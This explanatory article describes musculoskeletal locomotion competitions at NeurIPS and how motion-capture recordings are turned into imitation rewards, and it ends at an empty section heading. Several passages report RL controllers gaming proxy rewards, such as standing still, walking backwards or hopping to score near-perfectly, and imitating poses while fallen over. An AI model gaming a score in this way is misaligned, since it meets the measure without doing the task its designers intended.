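# Human motion capture and imitation learning in musculoskeletal locomotion competitions

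## What the competitions scored and why odd gaits scored well

Since 2017, researchers in biomechanics and machine learning have run competitions at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which teams build controllers for a simulated human body moved by muscles. Many times a second, the controller sets how hard to drive each muscle, and a physics simulator calculates whether the body walks, hops or falls over. The organisers would like simulations good enough to predict how a person will move after surgery or on a new prosthetic leg, but they rank teams by narrower measures: distance covered, closeness to a requested speed, and goals scored. Several entries ranked highly with gaits no person would use. Some teams trained their controllers to imitate motion capture, which is recorded movement of real people, usually made with cameras that track markers on the body.

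### Muscles, policies and rewards

A musculoskeletal model is a simulated skeleton that simulated muscles move by pulling on its bones. (Most simulated robots have a motor at each joint instead.) The usual recipe, according to Song, Kidziński and colleagues (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation*, is a set of rigid segments, rotating joints between them, and "Hill-type" muscles, whose force depends on their length and speed as well as on the command they receive. Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Run challenge*, give the equation for the model in the first of the contests:

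$$F = F_{\max}\,\big(a\, f_{\text{active}}(l)\, f_{\text{velocity}}(v) + f_{\text{passive}}(l)\big)$$

Here $F_{\max}$ is the strength of the muscle, which ranges from 557 to 9,594 newtons. The activation $a$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the muscle is working. Two of the functions scale the active force by the muscle's current length $l$ and velocity $v$, and the last adds the passive resistance of a stretched muscle. A controller sets $a$ indirectly, by sending an excitation that the activation follows with a lag. *Self Model for Embodied Intelligence* (Zuo, He and colleagues, 2023) uses default time constants of 10 milliseconds when activation rises and 40 when it falls. A body also has more muscles than it needs to move its joints, so different patterns of activation can produce the same movement.

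The controller is usually a neural network, called a policy, which reinforcement learning trains by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 contest and includes the teams' own accounts. At each time step, the simulator gave the policy 406 numbers about the body, such as joint angles, speeds, muscle lengths and forces under the feet. The policy returned 19 excitations, one per muscle. The simulator then moved the body forward by a hundredth of a second and returned a reward. Early in training, the excitations are close to random and the body collapses. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and repeats this over many attempts. The team that came second in 2018 used about 1.7 billion simulated steps.

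Unless someone adds examples of walking to the training, anything the designers want from the gait has to come from the reward or the physics of the body. Reinforcement learning had already trained humanoids with motors in their joints to run, but their movement was unrealistic. Kidziński and colleagues, who organised the first competition, conjectured that biologically accurate muscles would lead to more realistic results.

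The tasks changed from year to year. In 2017 teams had to make a two-dimensional model run as far as possible in ten seconds, over soft balls fixed to the ground. In 2018 the model became three-dimensional, with a prosthesis in place of its right lower leg, and had to follow a changing speed and direction. In 2019 the model had two whole legs again and had to walk to a target, stop, and set off for another. A second series, MyoChallenge, opened in 2022 with a hand that turned dice and balls (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *MyoChallenge 2025*). Its leg tasks were a game of chase tag in 2023, walking with a powered above-knee prosthesis on hills, rough ground and stairs in 2024, and a football penalty kick in 2025.

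### The 2018 score

The second and deciding round of the 2018 contest used this formula, in which $v$ is the velocity of the pelvis and $w$ the requested velocity:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(10-(v_{x,t}-w_{x,t})^2-(v_{z,t}-w_{z,t})^2-0.001\sum_{i=1}^{19}a_{t,i}^2\Big)$$

The 10 points per step are a reward for staying upright. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, or ten seconds, but ended immediately if the pelvis dropped below 0.6 metres, so a fall forfeited the reward for all the remaining steps. A perfect episode would score 10,000.

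The next two terms subtract the squared error in speed along the forward axis ($x$) and the sideways axis ($z$). The requested velocity started at 1.25 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace. It changed about three times per episode, by up to 0.5 metres per second in speed and up to 22.5 degrees in direction. Because the errors are squared, small ones reduce the score very little. Being off by 0.1 metres per second for the whole ten seconds loses 10 points out of 10,000, while being off by a full metre per second loses 1,000.

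The last term is effort, the sum of the squared muscle activations. The organisers added it to keep the movement natural, and biomechanists commonly use squared activation for this purpose. But the coefficient is so small that even if all 19 muscles were fully activated from the first step to the last, the total penalty would be only 19 points.

The formula measures the motion of only one point on the body, the pelvis. It has no term for which way the body faces, where the feet land, or whether both legs are used.

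### Standing still

Suppose the model stands still when the target speed is 1.25 metres per second. Its speed error is 1.25, which squares to 1.5625, so each step scores 10 − 1.5625, or about 8.44 points, minus a small penalty for effort. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, the total is roughly 8,440. A model that walks perfectly and then falls at step 800 scores 8,000. It would have to stay up for 844 steps to overtake the one that stood still.

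A policy that has not yet learned to walk, and falls whenever it tries, therefore scores higher by standing still. Several teams ran into this problem. Mattias Ljungström, who came fourth, found that the original reward produced agents that just stood there. He multiplied the speed penalty by eight and capped it at 12, which lowers the reward for standing still from 8.44 to −2. Jeremy Watson, who made no final submission, had the same problem and cut the constant in the reward from 10 to 2.

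This flaw was absent, or at least smaller, in the first round of the same contest. The target speed was 3 metres per second and each step earned 9 points minus the squared error in speed, so standing still earned nothing. The problem grew when the organisers lowered the target to walking speed but kept a large reward for survival.

Standing still scores 8,440, far below the top scores, so no leading team's final entry did it. That score still matters for training, because a policy can get stuck standing still. The problem among the top entries was that quite different gaits scored nearly the same.

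### The Dancer and the Jumper

The second-placed team, from the Swiss company NNAISENSE, knew that its learning algorithm improves a policy in small steps and rarely switches to another gait once one has formed. So it started 50 training runs in parallel, picked two with effective but different-looking gaits, and kept refining both.

One became the "Dancer". It sets off forwards on the prosthetic leg, turns round within the first few steps, and walks backwards from then on. The "Jumper" lifts the prosthetic leg and hops on the healthy one for the entire episode, with the prosthesis held out for balance. The team reported where each lost its points:

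| | Dancer | Jumper |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed error | −30.9 | −32.3 |
| Sideways speed error | −7.6 | −12.9 |
| Muscle effort | −6.9 | −5.8 |
| Average score | 9954.5 | 9949.0 |
| Standard deviation | 6.7 | 15.1 |

The scores for walking backwards and hopping on one leg differ by 5.5 points out of 10,000, about a third of the standard deviation of the Jumper's score. In the official results, NNAISENSE scored 3 points more than the third-placed team, 9950 to 9947.

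The effort row is the strangest, because the term was meant to favour natural movement, yet the hopping gait did better on it. The Dancer's 6.9-point penalty, spread over 1,000 steps and 19 muscles, implies an average squared activation of about 0.36, equivalent to every muscle working at 60 per cent of its maximum for ten seconds. That is very high for walking pace, probably in large part because the team's policies could only switch an excitation fully on or fully off. Even so, the penalty reduced the score by less than a tenth of one per cent.

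The winning team, from Baidu, also got odd gaits when it trained policies from scratch at around 1.25 metres per second. One model walked sideways like a crab, one bumped along, and one dragged a leg. The team called these gaits "nearly indistinguishable in the rewards", but they tended to fall when the requested velocity changed. A fall halfway through the task loses some 5,000 points, so the task's changes of speed and direction penalised some bad gaits that would have scored well at a steady velocity.

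The demand for robustness did not eliminate the Dancer or the Jumper, even though a single early fall would have ruined their average scores. NNAISENSE suspected that walking backwards was a more efficient way of coping with the changes. Requiring robustness narrows the range of gaits, but a gait that is robust for this model, with its muscles and foot contact, may not be one a person would use.

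### A bad reward or a bad search?

The odd gaits may have been the fault of the training rather than the score. The fifth-placed team, from Alibaba, observed that the environment favoured agents that kept to the target velocity, however unnatural their gait, but assumed that the best policy would move naturally. Song and colleagues suggest something similar when they discuss the following year's results. They say natural gaits are more efficient and agile, but training that improves a policy step by step often gets stuck in a local optimum. They add that there are many ways to move slowly and few ways to move very fast, so a policy trained only on slow walking has more poor solutions it could settle on.

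The 2018 table gives some support for this. Baidu won with a score of 9981. The team had trained its final policy to run fast and then slowed it down in stages, and the policy walked forwards with small steps that the team judged natural.

Still, a 31-point lead over NNAISENSE is weak evidence that the score rewarded a natural gait. The third-placed team found that most of the lost points were lost at the very start, when the model has to accelerate from rest to 1.25 metres per second. A model that speeds up evenly over the first half second loses about 26 points, too early to tell much about its gait. A faster start could therefore make up most of the 31-point gap. The two teams also used different algorithms, and nobody ran a comparison that would isolate the effect of gait.

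NNAISENSE itself blamed the reward, pointing out that people aren't rewarded for walking at a constant speed. Ordinary walking loses a few points under the formula because a walker's pelvis speeds up and slows down within every step. If its speed varies by, say, 0.1 metres per second either side of the requested speed, the squared errors add up to 5 points over an episode, which is almost the whole difference in score between the Dancer and the Jumper.

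The two diagnoses are compatible. If a natural gait scores a few dozen points more than a hop, but the policies between them fall and lose thousands, a method that improves the score in small steps is unlikely to get from the hop to the natural gait. Machine-learning researchers would call the 2018 score an underspecified reward, because very different behaviours, some wanted and some not, score almost the same under it. Its terms are also proxies, measurable quantities that one optimises in place of what one really wants. Pelvis velocity stood in for walking, and squared activation for naturalness. The reward for each time step spent upright was also a proxy, and the standing model collected most of it without walking.

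### The other contests

The 2017 score was distance run minus a penalty for ligament forces, meant to discourage movements that would injure a joint. The organisers set the penalty far too low by mistake. When Kidziński and colleagues compared the submitted controllers with people running at 4 metres per second, the simulated hips swung too far in both directions and the knees were too bent when the foot landed. The knee also reached its deepest bend around 80 per cent of the way through the stride instead of 65. The gaits were still recognisable as running. The model could move only in a single plane, which may explain part of the difference at the hip.

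For 2019 the organisers rewrote the reward to encourage natural movement. They compared speeds averaged over each footstep, so that the pelvis could speed up and slow down within a step as it does in people. They also penalised effort more heavily. A gait with the Dancer's muscle use would have lost about 170 of the 1,500 available points under the 2019 formula, against 7 of 10,000 the year before. The results improved somewhat. The winner turned to face its target and walked there with a relatively natural gait, though Song and colleagues judged it less like human walking than the gaits of earlier hand-designed controllers. The second and third entries often side-stepped towards the target. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* (2019), the official results page, lists their scores as 1347 and 1304, against 1490 for the winner, so this time the more natural walker had a clear lead.

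The MyoChallenge locomotion tracks went back to ranking by outcome. The chase tag leaderboard on MyoSuite's *MyoChallenge'23* (2023) lists points, score and time. MyoSuite's *MyoChallenge-2024 Documentations* list distance first, then time, then "pain" (how far the joints are forced past their range), then muscle activation, with each criterion used only to break ties on the one before. Ties on average distance would be rare, so pain and muscle activation would seldom affect the ranking. In 2025 goals came first, and effort decided only between teams whose success rates were within 10 per cent of each other.

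More detailed anatomy has not been enough to make gaits natural either. Zuo and colleagues built a full-body model with 700 muscle-tendon units, several dozen times the 2018 count, and found that a simple reward for forward velocity still produced a high-scoring but very unnatural gait. This contradicts the simple form of the 2017 conjecture. In the 2025 football track, the only team to score used a slow approach and a small kick. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between optimising a competition's objective and reproducing human movement.

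Recorded human motion is the obvious source of the missing information, but in 2017 the organisers barred experimental data and expected cheating to come mainly from controllers that tracked it. In 2018 they allowed it, but almost no team except the seventh-placed one used it. In 2019 they supplied recordings of human walking and running, but none of the top three teams used reference motion. By 2025 they were encouraging teams to use public motion-capture collections.

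Fairness was only one reason for their early reluctance. Kidziński and colleagues wanted simulations that could predict how a new device would change a person's movement, and they note that a study which takes recorded movement as given cannot do this. This was part of why they left the gait open, but a hopping gait can score well under a formula as open as the 2018 one. A recording of someone walking contains much of what that formula lacked: which way the body faces, what each leg does, and when each knee bends. Rewarding closeness to a recording may still not supply what the score left out, because closeness is also a measurable quantity that a policy can optimise.

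## Turning a motion recording into a reference for a muscle model

Motion-capture cameras record the positions of markers on a person's skin over time. A policy can't imitate these positions directly because it needs the joint angles and speeds of a particular simulated skeleton, whose bones differ in length from the person's and which may lack some joints or even a foot. Researchers call the converted recording a reference motion. The policy later earns reward for copying this motion, including its conversion errors.

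### From markers to joint angles

The first step is to choose a recording, and later steps cannot supply movements it lacks. A recording of straight walking contains no turns, for example, and one of an able-bodied person does not show how someone moves with a prosthesis.

The next step is to scale the model to the person. OpenSim, the Stanford simulation software behind the 2018 contest, uses a generic model with virtual markers in the same anatomical places as the real ones. According to OpenSim's *How Scaling Works*, the software resizes each body segment until the distances between virtual markers match the measured distances. If two thigh markers are 44 centimetres apart on the person and 40 on the model, the software lengthens the model's thigh by a tenth. This assumes that both sets of markers sit on the same spots of the same bone. A misplaced marker makes the model's thigh the wrong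 length, which shifts the knee and everything below it. Analysts repeatedly adjust the markers, the scaling and the fitted pose until the errors look acceptable.

Inverse kinematics then works backwards from marker positions to joint angles. For each frame of the recording, as OpenSim's *How Inverse Kinematics Works* explains, the software looks for the pose that best matches the markers in a weighted least-squares sense:

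$$\min_{q}\sum_i w_i\,\lVert x_i^{\text{exp}}-x_i(q)\rVert^2$$

Here $q$ lists the joint angles and the position and orientation of the pelvis, $x_i^{\text{exp}}$ is the measured position of marker $i$, and $x_i(q)$ is the position of the corresponding virtual marker in that pose. The weight $w_i$ is smaller for markers the analyst trusts less, such as those over soft tissue, which slides over the bone as the person moves.

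OpenSim's *Inverse Kinematics Best Practices* treats a maximum marker error of 2 to 4 centimetres as acceptable and a root-mean-square error below 2 centimetres as achievable. At the end of a 40-centimetre shin, 2 centimetres is about 3 degrees of rotation. A small marker error doesn't guarantee an accurate pose. If the skin of the thigh shifts all its markers in the same direction, the model can fit them closely while its thigh bone is in the wrong place.

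Because each frame is fitted separately, the angles jitter slightly from one frame to the next, and computing speeds amplifies the jitter. At 100 frames per second, an error that alternates between plus and minus a tenth of a degree is too small to notice in the angles, but it causes errors of 20 degrees per second in the speeds and 4,000 degrees per second squared in the accelerations. Analysts therefore smooth the data with a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes, before taking differences between frames. The filter also weakens real rapid changes, such as the heel hitting the ground, so removing more of the false accelerations also blunts the impact more.

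### Estimating the muscle commands

The reference now holds angles and speeds but no muscle excitations, and the angles don't determine them. Suppose a knee needs a torque of 20 newton-metres to follow the recording, and the muscles on both sides of it act with a lever arm of 4 centimetres. The knee moves the same way whether the extensors pull with 500 newtons while the flexors rest, or with 1,000 newtons while the flexors pull with 500.

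Computed muscle control (CMC) chooses one pattern of excitations by assuming that the body keeps its muscle commands small. OpenSim's *How CMC Works* describes a loop that starts by calculating the accelerations that would bring the model back towards the recording a short time $T$ ahead, usually about 10 milliseconds:

$$\ddot q^{*}(t+T)=\ddot q_{\text{exp}}(t+T)+k_v\big(\dot q_{\text{exp}}(t)-\dot q(t)\big)+k_p\big(q_{\text{exp}}(t)-q(t)\big)$$

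The last two terms correct the errors in speed and position that the simulation has built up. An optimiser then finds the controls, mostly muscle excitations, that produce these accelerations with the smallest sum of squares. The simulator applies them, moves the model forward by $T$, and the loop repeats.

Biomechanists call the middle step static optimisation because it solves each instant separately, so it can't, for example, minimise the energy used over a whole stride. In the knee example it would pick 500 newtons and resting flexors, whether or not the recorded person tensed both sides. The muscle states at the start are also unknown, so the analyst discards the first 30 milliseconds of the CMC run, which let them settle.

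Sometimes the muscles can't produce the desired accelerations, so OpenSim users add artificial actuators. Reserve actuators are motors at the joints that make up for weak muscles. Residual actuators push and twist the pelvis from outside the body, although no such external force exists in reality. They are needed because the recorded motion, the measured ground forces and the model's masses are rarely consistent. If the markers imply that a 75-kilogram model accelerates forwards at 0.8 metres per second squared, the net forward force on it must be 60 newtons. If the force plates in the laboratory floor measured only 45, the residual actuator supplies the other 15.

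The optimiser heavily penalises the use of residual and reserve actuators, so they should stay nearly idle. OpenSim's *CMC Best Practices* sets rough limits: peak residual forces below 10 to 20 newtons, residual moments below 75 newton-metres, and reserve torques below a tenth of the peak torque at the joint. If a simulation fails, the same page advises users to raise the actuators' limits by orders of magnitude until it runs, then gradually lower them again. Users who stop lowering them too early get a complete simulation, but of a motion that the muscles alone could not have produced.

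It is better to reduce the mismatch beforehand. Thelen and Anderson, who applied CMC to walking in a paper accepted in 2005, first recalculated the motion of the pelvis and lower back to make it consistent with the measured ground forces. OpenSim has a similar step between inverse kinematics and CMC. It shifts the torso's centre of mass and lets the joint angles depart from the fitted ones, which makes the reference more physically consistent but slightly less faithful to the markers.

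### Rane's three walking speeds

Lance Rane of Imperial College London, who came seventh in 2018, used this method to prepare his reference. He describes in Kidziński and colleagues how he started with a recording of a person without an amputation walking in a straight line at 1.36 metres per second. He resampled the marker paths to make three clips, with average speeds of 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 metres per second. The contest started at 1.25, and a single change could take the speed as low as 0.75 or as high as 1.75.

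For each clip, he placed virtual markers on the contest's model, leaving out markers for body parts the model lacked. He ran inverse kinematics to get joint angles, then computed muscle control (CMC) to get muscle excitations and states. He lists no residual-reduction step between inverse kinematics and CMC.

Resampling changes only the timing of the poses. Slowing the walk to 0.75 metres per second makes each stride last 1.8 times as long, but the steps stay the same length. When people slow down, they also change how they move. *Simulating human walking*, which trained a muscle model at several speeds, says that as speed rises, the foot is expected to spend a smaller share of the stride on the ground and the hip and ankle to move through larger angles. It also cites measurements in which the knee bends further during the swing at higher speeds. The slowed clip therefore keeps the hip, knee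 and ankle movements of a brisk walk.

The stretched clip is also inconsistent with gravity, which doesn't slow down with it. At 0.75 metres per second, all accelerations fall to 30 per cent of their recorded values. While a walker stands on one leg, the body is slightly to the side of the supporting foot and begins to topple away from it, at a rate that depends on how far to the side it is. The stretched clip keeps that distance but has less than a third of the sideways acceleration. A person walking that slowly would have to keep their weight more directly above the foot. The model can shift the pressure under its foot by a few centimetres, but beyond that it has to depart from the clip or rely on a residual force. The ground forces measured at 1.36 metres per second don't fit the stretched clip either, though OpenSim's *Getting Started with CMC* lists measured forces among the usual inputs.

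The alternative is to record people walking slowly. *A multimodal dataset of human gait at different walking speeds* (Schreiber and Moissenet, 2019) contains recordings of 50 adults at five speeds, three of them below 1.2 metres per second, with ground forces and muscle signals. The dataset came out too late for the 2018 contest.

The able-bodied walker was also a poor match for the model because the organisers had removed the three muscles that cross the ankle along with the model's right lower leg. Two of those are calf muscles, which push the body forwards at the end of a step. The recorded walker had two working calves, so a model that copies the recording exactly has to get the missing push from somewhere else, probably the hip.

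Real prosthesis users adapt to their device. *KinTwin* (Cotton, 2025) trained a simulated body to reproduce recordings of patients, and shows one trial from a person with an above-knee prosthesis on the left. In the simulation, the intact leg pushed forwards harder than the prosthetic one at the end of stance. This is a single trial with a different type of prosthesis, but an able-bodied reference leaves out this kind of asymmetry. The mismatch matters less for a contest about following a requested speed than for the organisers' larger aim of predicting how a person adapts to a device.

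### Why cloning the excitations failed

CMC had given Rane matched sequences of body states and excitations, which look like training data for behaviour cloning. In this method, a network learns by supervised training to output the demonstrator's action in each state. The network's small errors lead it into states that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger ones. DAgger tries to fix this by letting the network act and asking the demonstrator for the right action in the states the network reaches.

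Rane tried to initialise a policy from the CMC data, but this failed. He suggests that the cause may have been CMC's reliance on additional "residual" torque actuators. These actuators had helped the muscles move the model, so the same muscle excitations would produce a different motion in the contest's body, which lacked them.

Even forces within OpenSim's limits could matter. If a steady 20-newton push helps keep a 75-kilogram body on course, removing it makes the body drift by about 13 centimetres in the first second, not counting any toppling. Replaying a recorded list of excitations can't correct this drift, though a trained policy could. Rane offers this only as a possibility and reports no test of it. Compounding errors could also have made the cloned policy fall, and correcting them with DAgger requires a demonstrator that can label new states, which for CMC means solving the problem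 again from each one.

Cotton's experiments show that a residual force can greatly reduce failures, though in a body with motors at its joints. The policy failed to complete 3.8 per cent of the test recordings with an artificial force on the pelvis and 61.2 per cent without it. Removing the force raised the average error in joint angle only from 0.65 to 1.49 degrees, so joint angles close to the recording were not enough to keep the body up. The comparison overstates the problem for ordinary walking, because many of the patients leaned on canes, walkers, chairs or therapists that the simulation left out. The policy without the force was also still improving when training stopped.

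Rane dropped the cloning but used the states CMC had estimated, including muscle lengths and activations, to guide reinforcement learning.

### Larger collections and a 416-muscle body

Recent projects mostly start from public collections. AMASS (the Archive of Motion Capture as Surface Shapes) brings recordings from many laboratories into one format, SMPL, which describes a person by a few numbers for body shape and a pose for each frame. *KINESIS* (Simos, Chiappa and Mathis, 2025) used 1,054 clips from AMASS, originally from the KIT motion dataset, to train and test policies for muscle-driven legs. The clips total 1.8 hours and cover walking forwards and backwards, gradual turns, turning in place and running.

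Their preparation is much shorter than Rane's. They reduce the clips to 30 frames per second and compare the positions in space of the pelvis, knees, ankles and toes, adding the head for models with a controllable upper body. They need inverse kinematics only to set the model's starting pose. They don't estimate excitations, because reinforcement learning finds them during training. A penalty on muscle activity helps choose among the many excitation patterns that fit.

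*Comprehensive human locomotion and electromyography dataset* (Boo, Seo and colleagues, 2025) covers fewer activities in more detail. The dataset, Gait120, records 120 healthy men aged 20 to 59 performing seven tasks, including walking on level ground, slopes and stairs, and standing up from a chair. Its 6,882 movement cycles include joint angles and the electrical activity of muscles in the right leg, so it is useful for checking a trained policy as well as supplying a reference.

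Neither collection would have solved Rane's amputee problem. Cotton used 34 hours of video-based motion capture from 467 people, most with movement impairments and some with prosthetic legs. Such recordings make a more suitable reference possible, but they also include canes and physical help from other people, which a simulator has to account for.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic*, adapted AMASS recordings to a full-body model with 416 muscles. Fitting a recorded movement to a body with other proportions or joints is called retargeting. They mark 17 sites on the model, from the head to the toes, and proceed as follows:

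1. They put both bodies into a T-pose and adjust the SMPL body's shape, its overall scale and the offsets at its joints until it matches the muscle model.
2. They apply the same scaling to the recorded motion.
3. Inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that bring the model's sites to the scaled positions.
4. They interpolate the result to 100 frames per second and correct the height where the body floats or sinks into the ground.

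They tried two versions of the third step. Mocap-Body attaches massless guides to the sites and lets the physics simulator work out the joint angles. GMR-Fit builds on a method for humanoid robots from Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, and respects the joints' limits and the links between joints that move together. On 972 walking, turning and running clips, the average errors were:

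| | Mocap-Body | GMR-Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a joint past its limit | 12.26% | 0.27% |
| Frames more than 1 mm into the ground | 0.55% | 0.24% |
| Deepest penetration | 2 mm | 1 mm |
| Greatest height above the ground | 2.3 cm | 2.1 cm |
| Clips with a "tendon jump" | 30.1% | 3.2% |
| Position error (root-mean-square) | 3.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Computing time per frame | 0.076 s | 0.251 s |

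A tendon jump is a change in tendon length between two frames that is far larger than that tendon's recent changes. Jumps matter in a muscle model because a muscle's force depends on its length and how quickly that length changes. Li and colleagues found jumps in more than half of the GMR-Fit clips from a collection that includes martial-arts kicks. Some jumps come from real, very fast movements, so a jump is not always an error. Height above the ground needs similar care because a runner leaves the ground between steps.

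Li and colleagues then trained policies on both versions for 2 billion steps and tested them on 108 other clips. The policies completed about the same share, 80 per cent for Mocap-Body and 78 for GMR-Fit, with several points of variation on each. The joint-angle error was clearly larger with Mocap-Body, at 10.7 degrees against 8.0, which they think is probably because its targets were often out of the model's reach. Each policy's error is measured against its own reference, so a body that stops at its knee limit while the reference bends further shows an error even when it is walking sensibly.

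The table also can't show errors that both versions inherit from SMPL. As Li and colleagues explain, SMPL estimates joint positions from the skin surface, based on healthy people of average proportions. For a patient with an unusual build or gait, retargeting may smooth away the feature that a clinician wants to study.

### Faults to look for in a reference

Most of the evidence on how faults affect training comes from motor-driven humanoid robots. Araújo and colleagues converted 21 recordings with three methods and took a fourth version from Unitree, the robot's maker. They trained a separate policy on each version of each recording and traced low success rates to particular faults.

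**Ground penetration** was the most harmful flaw. One method placed the robot visibly below the floor in two long dances, by 60 centimetres in one case. In the training simulator, policies trained on that version completed none of their 100 attempts at either dance, while policies trained on the other three versions completed 99 or 100. The policy can't reach a pose with a foot under the floor because the simulator's contact force pushes the foot out. If training episodes start from poses in the reference, this force may also throw the body upwards as soon as an episode begins.

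Shallower penetration seems to be less serious. In *ReActor*, Müller, Serifi and colleagues (2026) tested the robot method behind GMR-Fit on a large part of AMASS. The method sank the robot more than a centimetre into the ground in 53 per cent of frames, at an average depth of 2.7 centimetres, but the trained policies still completed 90 per cent of their attempts. Two methods with no penetration reached 96 and 97 per cent, but they also differed from this one in other ways.

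Shifting the whole clip up or down is only a partial fix. AMASS clips often float above the floor or sink into it. When Araújo and colleagues used one tool's automatic correction, which moves the clip's lowest point to floor level, some sequences ended up floating by 30 centimetres or more. A single bad frame can cause this by raising the rest of the clip. The model can't push against the ground with its feet in the air, so the policy has to either stay below the reference's height or keep leaving the ground to match it.

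**Foot sliding** often comes from scaling. Suppose a retargeting method multiplies the pelvis's path by $s_{\text{root}}$ and the foot's position relative to the pelvis by $s_{\text{foot}}$. While the person's foot is planted, the model's foot then moves at

$$v_{\text{slide}}=(s_{\text{root}}-s_{\text{foot}})\,v_{\text{pelvis}}$$

If the legs are scaled to 80 per cent but the path stays at full length, the standing foot slides forward at 0.25 metres per second during a walk at 1.25 metres per second. Scaling the path by the same factor as the legs removes the sliding. In training, friction holds the foot in place, so the policy can't match the reference foot and pelvis at the same time. It may fall behind the reference, or shuffle and take extra steps to keep up. *OmniRetarget* (2025) found significant sliding and penetration with all the common open-source tools it tested, and higher training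 success with cleaner references. Sliding and penetration usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in success is due to sliding.

In a running clip with stops and starts, one method made the robot's legs intersect. The policy trained on that version completed 20 per cent of its attempts, compared with 100 per cent for the best version of the clip. The fault would have gone unnoticed in the 2018 contest's simulator, which didn't check for collisions between the legs. One team's model in that contest learned to walk with its legs crossed in a physically impossible way.

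Impossible accelerations show up in the reference as sudden jumps in a joint angle. At 100 frames per second, a 10-degree jump between frames requires the joint to suddenly move at 1,000 degrees per second. Muscles are even less able than motors to follow such a jump, because their activation lags behind the command. The tracking error should therefore spike at the same frame in every attempt, and if training ends an episode when the error gets too large, many episodes will end there.

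Training results can give little sign of a flawed reference, though. In one dance, Araújo and colleagues' method left repeated abrupt jumps at the robot's waist within ten seconds. The policy trained on that reference completed 96 per cent of its attempts in its training simulator, but 51 per cent in a second simulator with the noise and delays of a real robot.

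## Rewarding closeness to the recording: the 2018 prosthetics entry

After cloning the estimated muscle excitations failed, Lance Rane trained a walking policy by rewarding the model for staying close to his recording and starting training episodes from points along it. Both ideas came from computer animation, where *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) had trained simulated characters to copy walks, kicks and backflips. Those characters have motors at their joints. Their policy picks a target angle for each joint thirty times a second, and a simple controller turns the targets into torques.

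### How the reward measures closeness

At every step, the training program compares the character with the frame of the recording that belongs to that moment. The imitation reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$r^{I}=0.65\,r^{\text{pose}}+0.10\,r^{\text{speed}}+0.15\,r^{\text{ends}}+0.10\,r^{\text{mass}}$$

Each term is the exponential of a squared error with a minus sign in front. Hats mark values from the recording:

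$$r^{\text{pose}}=\exp\Big(-2\sum_j\lVert\hat q_j\ominus q_j\rVert^2\Big),\qquad r^{\text{speed}}=\exp\Big(-0.1\sum_j\lVert\hat{\dot q}_j-\dot q_j\rVert^2\Big)$$

$$r^{\text{ends}}=\exp\Big(-40\sum_e\lVert\hat p_e-p_e\rVert^2\Big),\qquad r^{\text{mass}}=\exp\big(-10\,\lVert\hat p_c-p_c\rVert^2\big)$$

The pose error is the angle, in radians, by which joint $j$ must rotate to match the recording. The speed error is the difference in how fast the joint turns. The last two terms compare positions in metres, first of the hands and feet, then of the body's centre of mass. Each term equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows, so the whole reward also lies between 0 and 1.

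Suppose that at some moment both hips, knees and ankles are 10 degrees off and the other joints match. Ten degrees is 0.175 radians, the six squares add up to 0.183, and the pose term is $\exp(-0.366)=0.694$. Suppose also that those six joints each turn 1 radian per second too slowly (0.549), that each foot is 5 centimetres out of place (0.819), and that the centre of mass is 5 centimetres out as well (0.975). The reward for the step is then

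$$0.65\times0.694+0.10\times0.549+0.15\times0.819+0.10\times0.975=0.73$$

The number in front of each sum, the error scale, looks like a detail, but it decides which improvements earn anything. Here is the pose term for the same six joints under the published scale of 2, and under scales ten times smaller and larger:

| Error at each of the six joints | Scale 0.2 | Scale 2 | Scale 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
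| 40° | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20° | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 10° | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 5° | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

With the small scale, a policy that is 10 degrees off at every leg joint already gets 96 per cent of the reward, so improving adds little. With the large scale, a policy early in training gets almost no extra reward for reducing its error from 40 degrees to 20, so the learning algorithm has no slope to follow. The published scale rewards improvement most when the error is around 12 degrees, which suits a policy that already moves roughly like the recording.

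Because the errors are summed before the exponential is applied, a large error at one joint also reduces the reward for improving the others. If a prosthetic ankle cannot bend as the recorded ankle did and stays 20 degrees off, it multiplies the pose term by 0.78, so any improvement at another joint earns 22 per cent less. This matters when the model is missing a foot and the reference motion comes from someone with two feet.

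The reward doesn't require an exact match, though, so the policy can correct a reference that is physically wrong. Peng and colleagues copied joint angles from their 45-kilogram humanoid to a model of the Atlas robot, which weighs almost four times as much, and trained new policies that walked, ran and flipped. They also trained the humanoid to do a cartwheel under the moon's gravity, where it earned 0.69 of the maximum reward, compared with 0.80 under Earth's. Rane's slowed-down clip needed a similar adjustment, because its accelerations weren't consistent with normal gravity.

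### Starting in the middle of the movement

Training episodes usually start from one fixed pose. This makes a backflip hard to learn, because a character that jumps before it has learned to land receives less reward than one that stays on the ground. Reference state initialisation instead starts each episode with the pose and speeds from a random point in the recording. Some episodes then begin in mid-air, so the policy can practise landing before it can jump.

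Peng and colleagues also ended an episode as soon as the torso or head touched the ground, with no reward for the remaining steps. Without that rule, some characters fell over and imitated the recorded movement lying down. They could still earn reward this way because the pose and speed terms make up three quarters of the reward's weighting, and an elbow or knee can match its recorded angle whichever way up the body is.

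They then trained policies without one or the other. The figures are shares of the maximum imitation reward, mostly from a single training run each:

| | Full method | Fixed starting pose | No early ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 79% | 73% | 38% |
| Sideflip | 82% | 72% | 36% |
| Spinkick | 85% | 86% | 36% |
| Walk | 98% | 98% | 97% |

In the backflip row, the policy that always started from a fixed pose earned 92 per cent as much reward as the full method, yet it never turned over in the air. It only made a small backwards hop and stayed upright. An imitation reward can therefore give nearly the same score to very different movements, as the 2018 competition score did with the Dancer and the Jumper. Most of a backflip clip probably consists of crouching, taking off and recovering, and a hop reproduces much of that.

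Walking was the same with either kind of start. This result gave no reason to expect reference state initialisation to matter much for Rane.

### Rane's two phases

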